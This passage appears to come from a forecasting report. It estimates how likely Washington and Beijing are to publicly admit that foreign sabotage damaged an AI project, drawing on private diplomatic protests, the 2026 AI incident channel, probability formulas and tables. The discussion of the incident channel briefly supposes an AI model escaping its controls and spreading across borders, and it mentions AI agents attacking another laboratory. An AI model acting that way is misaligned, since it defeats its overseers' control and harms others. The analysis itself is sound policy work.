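Beijing's choice could change in two circumstances. The first is if Chinese citizens can already see the damage, for instance after a drone strike or a long failure of a popular service, because foreign sabotage would then be less shameful than incompetence. The second is if Xi decides to use the loss. He already describes technological self-reliance as a struggle against foreign chokeholds, and he could cite a wrecked data centre as evidence to justify an emergency programme or abandon the AI dialogue with Washington. Both are possible, but neither is likely after a covert attack on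 a single training run. After such an attack, concern for prestige makes Beijing less likely than Washington to give the full admission that the forecast requires, though Beijing may be just as quick to make accusations.

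## Allowing for admissions made only in private

A government that discovers sabotage can tell the attacker that it knows without telling its own public. Under the forecast's rule, this counts as a no, however blunt the private message is. Governments may often choose this response because it offers some of the benefits of a public statement with less political harm.

### Confronting the attacker quietly

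Suppose Washington traces the altered cooling pumps from the earlier example to a Chinese intelligence service. The American ambassador could show Chinese officials enough evidence to prove it, demand that the service leave every other American network, and say what will follow if it refuses. Hawks in Congress would not hear the demand, so they could not ask why the president had failed to retaliate. Beijing could comply without appearing to give in. The political scientist Shuhei Kurizaki argued in 2007 that a private threat can succeed because it leaves the other side room to back down.

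Washington could also promise to publish nothing if the intrusions stop. That bargain would make the secrecy explicit, whereas the rivals in Carson's theory never have to discuss it. The promise is useful only while the story stays unpublished, so a government has a reason to delay any public statement during the negotiation, possibly beyond the forecast's 12 months.

The main drawback of admitting sabotage only in private is that the victim's threats become less credible. Rivals take a public threat more seriously because a leader who fails to carry it out suffers politically, and a private threat carries less of that risk. The attacker may conclude that the victim fears publicity more than it resents the damage, and strike again. The victim can make its threat more convincing by showing better evidence, but the evidence may reveal how its spies obtained it.

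The victim also loses credibility at home if the secret gets out. Voters would learn that officials had hidden the attack from them while discussing it with the foreign government responsible. In the decision rule, this increases *L*, the extra harm from getting caught.

Briefing allies has different benefits, because they can search their own data centres for the same intruder, add evidence, and prepare a joint accusation. But each briefing adds people who could leak the secret. According to the Washington Post, the US National Security Agency discovered in autumn 2020 that Chinese military hackers had entered Japan's classified defence networks. The agency's director and the deputy national security adviser flew to Tokyo to warn the government. After the newspaper published the story in August 2023, Japan's defence minister said he could not confirm that any secrets had leaked. This case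 involved espionage rather than sabotage, and the ally informed the victim rather than the victim informing its ally. But the two governments kept a serious intrusion from the public for almost three years, and Japan did not clearly admit it even after the story came out.

### Two exchanges that became public

In 2016 the Obama administration confronted Russia privately and publicly over its interference in the American election. Obama told Vladimir Putin to "cut it out" at a summit in Hangzhou in early September. On 7 October his officials publicly accused Russia of directing the theft of emails from American political organisations. On 31 October the administration sent Russia another private warning over a communications link that the two countries had set up to reduce nuclear risks and extended to cyber incidents in 2013.

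That last message was stronger than the public accusation. In the text NBC News later quoted, the United States told Russia that "international law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace", and that it would hold Russia to those standards. A Washington Post columnist revealed the message in mid-November, about two weeks after it was sent, and the White House confirmed it. Obama described the Hangzhou conversation at a press conference in December. That conversation came about a month before the public accusation, so a private protest doesn't rule out a public one. How well the private protests worked is disputed. Obama said he saw no further tampering with the election process after September, but WikiLeaks went on publishing the stolen emails until the vote.

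The second exchange took place in Geneva in December 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported on 10 April 2025 that American officials had complained there about Volt Typhoon, a campaign of Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure. They warned that the United States could see such access to civilian systems as preparation for war. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry, replied by linking the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. He did not say outright that China was responsible, but most of the American delegation took his remarks as a tacit admission and a warning to stay out of a conflict over Taiwan.

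The evidence for this account is limited to unnamed people familiar with the meeting, and neither government is known to have published a record of it. The State Department would not discuss the meeting, and the Chinese embassy accused Washington of using cybersecurity to smear China. The Americans may also have read too much into an ambiguous reply. If they understood Wang correctly, Beijing acknowledged in private what it had publicly dismissed as an American invention, because the acknowledgement was useful as a threat.

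Wang was speaking for the alleged attacker at Geneva, and the United States, the victim, had already described the intrusions in public. The meeting is therefore not enough evidence to infer that a sabotaged Chinese government would complain privately while denying the damage at home. It does suggest that Chinese officials can say different things in private and in public.

### The incident channel of September 2026

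The United States and China have since agreed to build a channel for AI incidents. It grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, after which the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The ministry said the dialogue was meant to promote AI's development and improve its governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

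Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. According to the American fact sheet on their summit, the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The fact sheet does not define an incident, though Washington had originally proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). It was also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

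Bessent gave a fuller description in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Either nation could use the channel to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But he gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

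Chinese leaders have described the talks more broadly. In September Xi said that the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). When he met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for more communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi did not specify in either remark which incidents China would report.

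The Shenzhen meeting produced other announcements about AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement, so the public learned of it from a television interview. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that there were no details on what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

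As of early December, neither government was known to have opened the channel or sent an alert through it. The next occasion for an announcement is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the two leaders expect to meet for the fourth time this year.

### Could it carry a complaint of sabotage?

Bessent's description fits an accident better than an attack. In it, the country whose model has caused or suffered trouble informs the other, perhaps because a model has escaped its controls and is spreading across borders. A sabotaged government would instead be accusing the other country of causing the trouble.

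His wording doesn't exclude such a complaint. A corrupted training run is a serious incident involving the victim's model, so Washington could report the damage and ask Beijing what it knew. Destroyed transformers or a bombed building would be harder to fit within that wording, although they might have qualified under the original American proposal. The link that Obama used in 2016 had clearer terms, since the 2013 agreement allowed either government to make formal inquiries about cyber incidents of national concern.

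The channel's terms may matter little in practice. A government with a serious complaint can raise it through its ambassador, its intelligence service or the next leaders' meeting, and will not drop it because the channel was designed for something else. The channel would mainly help by giving officials a known contact when they have only hours to act.

It could also prevent a false accusation. If American AI agents attacked a Chinese laboratory, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the damage for sabotage, and a prompt alert from Washington could persuade it otherwise. The alert would not be an admission of sabotage, because no hostile state would have been behind the attack. But a saboteur could send the same alert as a cover story, blaming a runaway model. The victim would have to decide whether to believe its rival, and might take longer to conclude that the damage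 was deliberate.

### Governments can report only what they know

Lizzi Lee, who studies China's economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin see a more basic obstacle. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, they argue that AI companies in both countries do not yet supply the information the channel would need.

In the United States, federal bills on reporting AI incidents have stalled, and the voluntary accord of September 2026 does not require companies to inform a regulator. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report breaches, hacking and other AI incidents, but it cannot compel anyone to use them. The government's AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

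China's government, by contrast, has ample authority over companies, but several agencies share oversight of AI, and some lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or inspect its internal records. Lee and Hedlin want the United States to make its testing rules binding and China to bring its authority and expertise together.

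That argument is about model safety and applies only partly to sabotage. Chinese companies must already report damaged networks within hours, so Beijing should hear of a wrecked cluster quickly, even if it struggles to diagnose a subtly corrupted model. American intelligence agencies may learn of an attack without any report from the developer. The gap in reporting matters most when an American company suffers unexplained damage and tells nobody, because Washington could not then protest in private or in public, and the forecast's window would not open.

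### The effect on the forecast

A private protest lowers the chance of a public statement because it can achieve some of what the statement was for. In the decision rule's second invented case (*A* = 2, *L* = 8), a government should speak when *p*, the chance of exposure, is above 0.2. Suppose 2 units of the expected gain from speaking came from making the attacker stop, and a private protest achieves that. The net loss from speaking is then 4 units, and the threshold rises to 4/12, or about 0.33. If the people who learn of the protest raise *p* from 0.25 to 0.3, a government that would have admitted the attack will now hide it, even though exposure has become more likely.

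Leaks lead to some of the public admissions that private protest would otherwise prevent. The table covers 100 hypothetical cases in which a government discovers sabotage. It assumes that half of the governments that would have admitted the sabotage publicly protest in private instead, that a private protest raises the share of hidden cases exposed within a year from 10% to 25%, and that governments confirm half of the exposed cases.

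| Outcome within 12 months | Without private protests | With private protests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government speaks unprompted | 40 | 20 |
| Government hides the attack at first | 60 | 80 |
| Somebody exposes a hidden attack | 6 | 20 |
| Government then confirms it | 3 | 10 |
| Total admissions | 43 | 30 |

With these numbers, exposures more than triple but admissions fall by almost a third. Leaks would have to expose about 58% of the hidden cases within the year to bring admissions back to 43.

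There are too few real cases to supply better figures. Two of the three became public within a year, the 2016 message after about two weeks and the Geneva exchange after about four months. The warning to Japan took almost three years. Only the White House in 2016 plainly confirmed the story, and it had already accused Russia, so the assumed confirmation rate of half of all leaks may be too high. This comparison also omits private exchanges that never leaked.

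A leaked protest would at least make the forecast easier to judge. It would show that the government knew of the attack and that the 12-month window had opened by the date of the protest.

American officials were among the sources in all three cases, which should worry Beijing more than Washington. If the United States complained privately to China, Chinese officials would be unlikely to tell a newspaper, so any leak would most likely come from American officials. If China were the one complaining, it would have to rely on American officials to keep its complaint secret. They would have strong reasons to protect a covert operation, but a hostile Congress might still learn of it. A Chinese government determined to hide the damage may therefore not complain even in private.

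## Turning the evidence into probabilities

No published forecast or expert survey appears to address whether Washington or Beijing would admit that sabotage had damaged an AI project. The closest forecasts are about whether an attack will happen, so an estimate has to combine component probabilities.

### Forecasts on nearby questions

At a 2023 workshop run by the forecasting company Good Judgment, forecasters put a 2% chance on the US government accusing a foreign state of a destructive cyberattack on American critical infrastructure before 2025 (*Will the US publicly accuse a state actor*, 2023). That figure is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance of an accusation after one. It could combine a 2.5% chance of an attack with an 80% chance of an accusation, or a 10% chance of an attack with a 20% chance of an accusation. Without knowing how likely the forecasters thought an attack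 was, we can infer almost nothing from the 2% about Washington's candour.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) has the same limitation. Its 67 forecasters gave a 4% chance that such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country by July 2026, and no such attack did.

Other forecasts cover AI and conflict more broadly, but they don't help predict what a victim's government would say after sabotage. On a play-money market, *AI Warning Signs*, about ten traders gave a 59% chance that some state would attack another, or threaten to, because of its AI progress before 2030. That is too few traders to rely on, and a threat alone would count as a yes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event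 would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters expected cyberattacks to be among the most likely causes.

### A formula with three inputs

Suppose the government has concluded that a hostile state damaged a frontier AI project. Over the next 12 months, either somebody else reveals the attack before the government speaks, or nobody does. The chance of an admission is then

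P(admission) = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *s*

where *p* is the chance that somebody else reveals the attack first, *a* is the chance that the government then admits it within the 12 months, and *s* is the chance that the government admits it when nobody has revealed it.

For a cyberattack that destroys a model's weights or disables a training cluster, reasonable first guesses for the United States are *p* = 0.7, *a* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.25. They give 0.56 + 0.075 = 0.635, or about 64%. For China, first guesses of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.15 give 0.15 + 0.105 = 0.255, or about 26%. All six inputs are judgements, and most look too high compared with the record.

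### Revising the American inputs

An exposure rate of 0.7 suits a listed developer whose loss is material, because the Attorney General can delay its filing by only about four months without the SEC's agreement. That rate is too high for a giant company that decides the loss is immaterial, or for a private laboratory. OpenAI's staff, for example, kept the 2023 breach out of the press for about 15 months. If half of the likely victims have a 0.8 chance of exposure and half have 0.4, the average is 0.6.

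The American record offers four useful cases for *a*, in which the attacker or the press made a foreign attack public before the government did. Officials confirmed the Sony, Las Vegas Sands and Salt Typhoon attacks within about three months of the publicity, but took about 21 months to confirm the agent.btz intrusion. Three out of four is 0.75, but an estimate from four cases could easily be wrong. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67.

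A probability of 0.6 seems better than 0.8 for two reasons. If the exposure comes in the eleventh month, officials will have little time left to respond. They might also confirm a hack without mentioning AI, as they named the sectors that Volt Typhoon had entered but not the victims. A hostile Congress from January 2027 would make an admission more likely, but probably not by enough to justify 0.8.

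For *s*, 0.2 is more reasonable than 0.25. The U.S. government did speak first about the personnel records stolen in 2015 and about Volt Typhoon, but in both cases it had many people or companies to warn. After an attack on one AI developer, officials could warn the other laboratories by telephone and protest to the attacker in private.

### Revising the Chinese inputs

Foreign reporters found out about the delay to DeepSeek's R2 model, but nobody has shown that they could discover a hidden attack that caused such a delay. The attacker's own officials might talk, as American officials did about the sunken submarine. An exposure rate of 0.25 allows for both possibilities.

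The first guess for *a* looks much too high. Beijing is not known to have confirmed the submarine's loss or the theft of the Shanghai police records, and no ministry is known to have said that a foreign state was behind the attacks on DeepSeek. Beijing did denounce the bombing of the Kashmir Princess. That makes one case out of four, or (1 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.33 after the same correction. Because that case is more than 70 years old, the estimate should be no higher than 0.3.

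Beijing's accusations that the United States hacked at least four Chinese institutions are weak evidence for a high *s*. Beijing could have kept quiet about the hacks, but none of its accusations admitted any destruction. After a successful attack, it could announce the break-in and leave out the lost training run. A value of 0.1 allows for the possibility that Xi would want to use the loss.

| Input | US, first guess | US, revised | China, first guess | China, revised |
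| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *p*, exposure by somebody else | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| *a*, admission after exposure | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| *s*, admission without exposure | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| **Chance of admission** | 64% | 44% | 26% | 15% |

### The input that matters most

Raising *p* by 0.1 adds 4 percentage points to the probability for the United States and 2 for China. The same increase in *a* adds 6 points for the United States and 2.5 for China, and the same increase in *s* adds 4 for the United States and 7.5 for China.

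The American estimate therefore depends most on how officials react once the story is out (*a*). The Chinese estimate depends most on how often Beijing would volunteer the news (*s*), because three-quarters of the Chinese cases stay hidden from outsiders. Public cases are a fair guide to *a*, since an exposed attack is visible whether or not the government confirms it. The Chinese estimate is harder to make because public cases leave out the attacks that a government successfully hid, which makes them a poor guide to *s*.

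The inputs *p* and *s* are also connected, because a government that expects exposure has a reason to speak first. Anything that raises *p* should therefore raise *s*. If *p* for the United States rose from 0.6 to 0.7 and *s* rose from 0.2 to 0.25, the estimate would rise from 44% to about 50%, compared with 48% if only *p* rose.

### Estimates for five kinds of attack

The next table applies the formula to each kind of attack. The ranges show roughly how much the answer changes with other defensible inputs. For an American cyberattack, inputs of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 give 26%, while 0.75, 0.75 and 0.3 give 64%.

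| Attack | Victim | *p*, *a*, *s* | Estimate | Range | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupted data or degraded run | US | 0.15, 0.5, 0.1 | 16% | 5–30% | Few people would know, and a late model needs no explanation |
| | China | 0.05, 0.25, 0.05 | 6% | 1–15% | Outsiders could hardly ever prove it |
| Destructive cyberattack | US | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 44% | 25–65% | Securities law and the press limit how long the secret lasts |
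| | China | 0.25, 0.3, 0.1 | 15% | 5–30% | Beijing can report the break-in and omit the damage |
| Sabotage of power or cooling | US | 0.5, 0.55, 0.2 | 38% | 20–60% | Many people inspect the equipment, but an accident is a believable story |
| | China | 0.2, 0.3, 0.08 | 12% | 4–25% | Local officials can report an electrical fault |
| Insider or tampered hardware | US | 0.3, 0.55, 0.25 | 34% | 15–55% | An indictment would count, but may take over a year |
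| | China | 0.1, 0.3, 0.12 | 14% | 5–30% | Catching a traitor makes good publicity, though losing a model does not |
| Drone, missile or explosion | US | 0.98, 0.9, 0.5 | 89% | 75–97% | Nobody could hide a strike, and Congress would ask what it had destroyed |
| | China | 0.95, 0.65, 0.3 | 63% | 40–85% | Beijing would denounce a strike but might not mention AI |

The estimates for strikes assume that most involve drones or missiles. A lone explosion with no visible attacker would be much easier to explain as an accident, so the probability of admission would be near the bottom of the range.

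A forecaster who does not know what kind of attack to expect needs an average across the types. Suppose that of every 100 acts of sabotage a government discovers, 15 corrupt data, 40 are destructive cyberattacks, 20 hit power or cooling, 15 involve insiders or hardware, and 10 are strikes. This mix is another guess. It puts the average chance of an admission at about 42% for the United States and 18% for China. Strikes account for more than a third of the Chinese figure, though they are only a tenth of the attacks. Without them, the averages fall to 36% and 13%, which are the better figures for a forecaster who expects only covert sabotage.

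### Naming the attacker

A government can admit an attack without naming the attacker, so a full attribution is less likely than an admission. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) compares 164 occasions on which four governments publicly tied a cyber operation to another state. The United States accounted for 109 of them, Germany for 32, Australia for 17 and Japan for six. These totals show that Washington often names attackers, but not how often it admits an attack without naming anyone, because the study covers only accusations.

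Six American cases give a rough rate for how often officials name the attacker. They did so after Sony, Las Vegas Sands, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, but did not name the country behind agent.btz and never formally named the one behind the personnel records breach. Four out of six is 0.63 with Laplace's correction. The two exceptions date from 2010 and 2015, and Washington has grown more willing to name states since then. For example, NSA releases in August and December 2025 attributed campaigns to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. A probability of about 70% that American officials would name the attacker therefore seems fair.

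New hacking tools could lower that figure. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) reports that somebody breached an unclassified American intelligence system with ARTEX, an AI tool that the FBI had warned could automate sophisticated attacks. If several countries' hackers use the same tool, investigators will have fewer distinctive habits to identify them by.

Beijing blamed the United States in all four of its accusations over Chinese institutions. OODA Loop's *China Ups Its Game Against the U.S. by Naming Names* argues that Chinese police named three alleged NSA agents in 2025 to make such complaints more credible, since nobody expected an arrest. Admitting sabotage would help Beijing most as a way to accuse the country responsible, so if it did admit sabotage by the United States, there might be an 85% chance that it would name Washington. It would probably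 be more reluctant to name a friendlier country, such as Russia.

For a destructive cyberattack, these rates produce the following forecast:

| Outcome within 12 months | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admission that names the attacker | 31% | 13% |
| Admission that names nobody | 13% | 2% |
| No admission | 56% | 85% |

### Crises, thaws and failed attacks

A crisis could raise or lower the estimates. While leaders are still trying to avoid a war, an admission adds to the pressure to retaliate, and Carson's theory predicts that both sides will prefer secrecy. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security specialists. Of these, 54% thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% thought it would reduce it. Officials who share that fear of escalation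 would have reason to keep an attack secret.

Once the two countries are openly attacking each other, keeping sabotage secret can no longer prevent the fighting. The government then needs public support, and it can point to a wrecked laboratory to help justify the sacrifices of war. But wartime governments also hide damage that would encourage the enemy, as the US government did after a Japanese balloon interrupted plutonium production at Hanford. The table's probability of an admission therefore rises less than the number of accusations would.

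A diplomatic thaw should lower the estimates, though less than might be expected, because both governments have made public complaints shortly before summits. On 23 April 2026, weeks before Trump travelled to Beijing, American agencies joined allies in warning about covert networks used by several hacking groups linked to China, according to an NSA (2026) press release. The distillation accusations had similar timing. Beijing made its accusation over the time centre 11 days before Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. But a complaint about successful sabotage would harm a summit more than any of these.

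Strictly speaking, the forecast does not apply to a failed attack, because nothing has been damaged, but a forecaster can still estimate whether the government would announce the attempt. In August 2026 the US Justice Department described a long Chinese hacking campaign and listed failed attempts as well as successful ones, according to Antena 3's *Atac cibernetic masiv în SUA* (2026), a Romanian article based on a Reuters report. The failures included an attempt on NASA's network in 2019, which became public after seven years, and attempts on the Senate and an American hospital in March 2026, which became public after five months.

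Failed attacks are less likely to become public on their own, because they cause no outage or delay. They can also be missing from statistics. EuRepoC (2026) notes that a severe attack on Poland's electricity grid in 2025 did not affect the measured intensity of attacks because defenders stopped it. But a government has less to be ashamed of when it stops an attack, and this matters most in Beijing.

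| Situation, for a cyberattack | US: *p*, *a*, *s* | US estimate | China: *p*, *a*, *s* | China estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary rivalry | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 44% | 0.25, 0.3, 0.1 | 15% |
| Crisis that leaders hope to contain | 0.6, 0.45, 0.1 | 31% | 0.25, 0.2, 0.05 | 9% |
| Open attacks have begun | 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 | 58% | 0.35, 0.45, 0.2 | 29% |
| Diplomatic thaw | 0.6, 0.55, 0.12 | 38% | 0.25, 0.25, 0.07 | 12% |
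| The attack failed (chance of announcing the attempt) | 0.3, 0.65, 0.25 | 37% | 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 | 32% |

Failure lowers the American figure slightly and doubles the Chinese one, so the two governments end up close together.

### How these forecasts go wrong

The most common mistake is probably to treat espionage as sabotage. A forecaster might support a high American estimate mainly with stolen personnel files, tapped telephone networks and distilled models, which are all examples of copying. American officials readily confirm such thefts, so these examples might suggest *a* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5, which would raise the estimate for a destructive cyberattack from 44% to 74%. Published forecasts usually avoid this error by defining their terms. The RAND forecasters could not count espionage that disrupted nothing, and Good Judgment ruled that state-backed intrusions into American water systems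 in 2024 had not been destructive enough to count.

Another mistake is to count a company's statement as the government's. A forecaster who does this will answer yes as soon as the developer tells its investors about an intruder. If half of the American exposures come from the developer itself, counting those as government admissions would raise the estimate from 44% to 56%. Figures borrowed from other forecasts can contain the same error, since the RAND Forecasting Initiative accepted attributions by security firms and technology companies as well as by governments.

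The accusations China has made since 2022 contradict the assumption that Beijing never admits anything, which leads some people to give China a figure near zero for every kind of attack, including a missile strike. That assumption used to be more reasonable. According to the security company SentinelOne, China's leading security firms never independently traced hacking inside the country to American groups between the first reports linking Washington to Stuxnet and the summer of 2021. Rupp and Paulus note that the Chinese government began making its own public accusations in 2020. *Striking the Right Balance*, from the European think tank interface, lists China among the states that increasingly use public attribution. Setting *s* to zero for a cyberattack would lower the Chinese estimate from 15% to 7.5%.

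A new Chinese accusation should raise the estimated probability that Beijing would disclose a failed attack or name the attacker. It should hardly change the probability that Beijing would admit successful sabotage, unless Beijing also describes a loss.

Delay is easy to overlook because people tend to remember that a government spoke and forget how long it took. A forecaster who ignores it gives the same probability for "within 12 months" as for "ever". If only two-thirds of eventual admissions arrive within the year, a 44% chance of an admission in that time implies a 66% chance of one eventually, and confusing the two overstates the 12-month forecast by 22 percentage points. EuRepoC finds that most public attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, but some take 50 months or longer. Its figures include attributions by private companies and by the attackers themselves,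 and official attributions tend to be slower than leaks. For example, the Justice Department announced in August 2026 that hackers had entered three Energy Department laboratories in August 2024, and it did not name the laboratories. Officials may have identified the intruders much later than August 2024, so the delay under the forecast's rule could be shorter.

The last error is to take rates from cases that are known only because they became public. Collecting more cases does not fix this, because even the 3,416 incidents in EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* all come from public information. A forecaster has made this mistake if they use the same observed rate for both *a* and *s*, or make no allowance for hidden attacks. *Public Secrets* found that victims went public in half of the known operations. Using that rate as *s* raises the American estimate from 44% to 56% but triples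 the Chinese estimate, from 15% to 45%, because the error does more harm where more attacks stay hidden.

### What should change the estimates

The table shows how far, in percentage points, several events should move the estimates for a destructive cyberattack. The changes come from putting new inputs into the formula and rounding the result.

| Event | Change for the US | Change for China |
| --- | --- | --- |
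| A journalist, the developer or a leaker exposes the attack in question | +15 | +15 |
| The same government admits a different act of AI sabotage | +15 | +15 |
| Beijing admits that a foreign state badly damaged another strategic programme | 0 | +10 |
| A leak proves that the same government hid AI sabotage for more than a year | −10 | −5 |
| Congress requires developers to publish serious AI incidents | +10 | 0 |
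| The government takes over frontier training as a classified project | −25 | −5 |
| The two governments agree to use their incident channel for complaints of sabotage | −5 | −3 |

Moving American frontier work into a classified project would have the largest effect because it would lower all three inputs. With *p* = 0.3, *a* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.1, the estimate falls to 19%, close to the Chinese figure. The same change would have a smaller effect in China because the government already controls much of what its companies can say.

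The forecaster should not simply add these changes together. If Congress required publication and the developer then published the attack, the law would already have had its effect by making the exposure more likely. The forecaster should then drop *p* and use *a* alone, which is 60% for the United States and 30% for China.

The probability of a confirmation should fall the longer a government stays silent after an exposure. Suppose that half of the confirmations made within a year come in the first four months, and three-quarters in the first eight. An American estimate that begins at 60% should fall to 0.30/0.70, or 43%, after four silent months and to 0.15/0.55, or 27%, after eight. A Chinese estimate that begins at 30% should fall to about 18% and then 10%. An official's "no comment" does not change this forecast, but publicly blaming a faulty valve makes a later admission more embarrassing,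 so the estimate should then fall faster.
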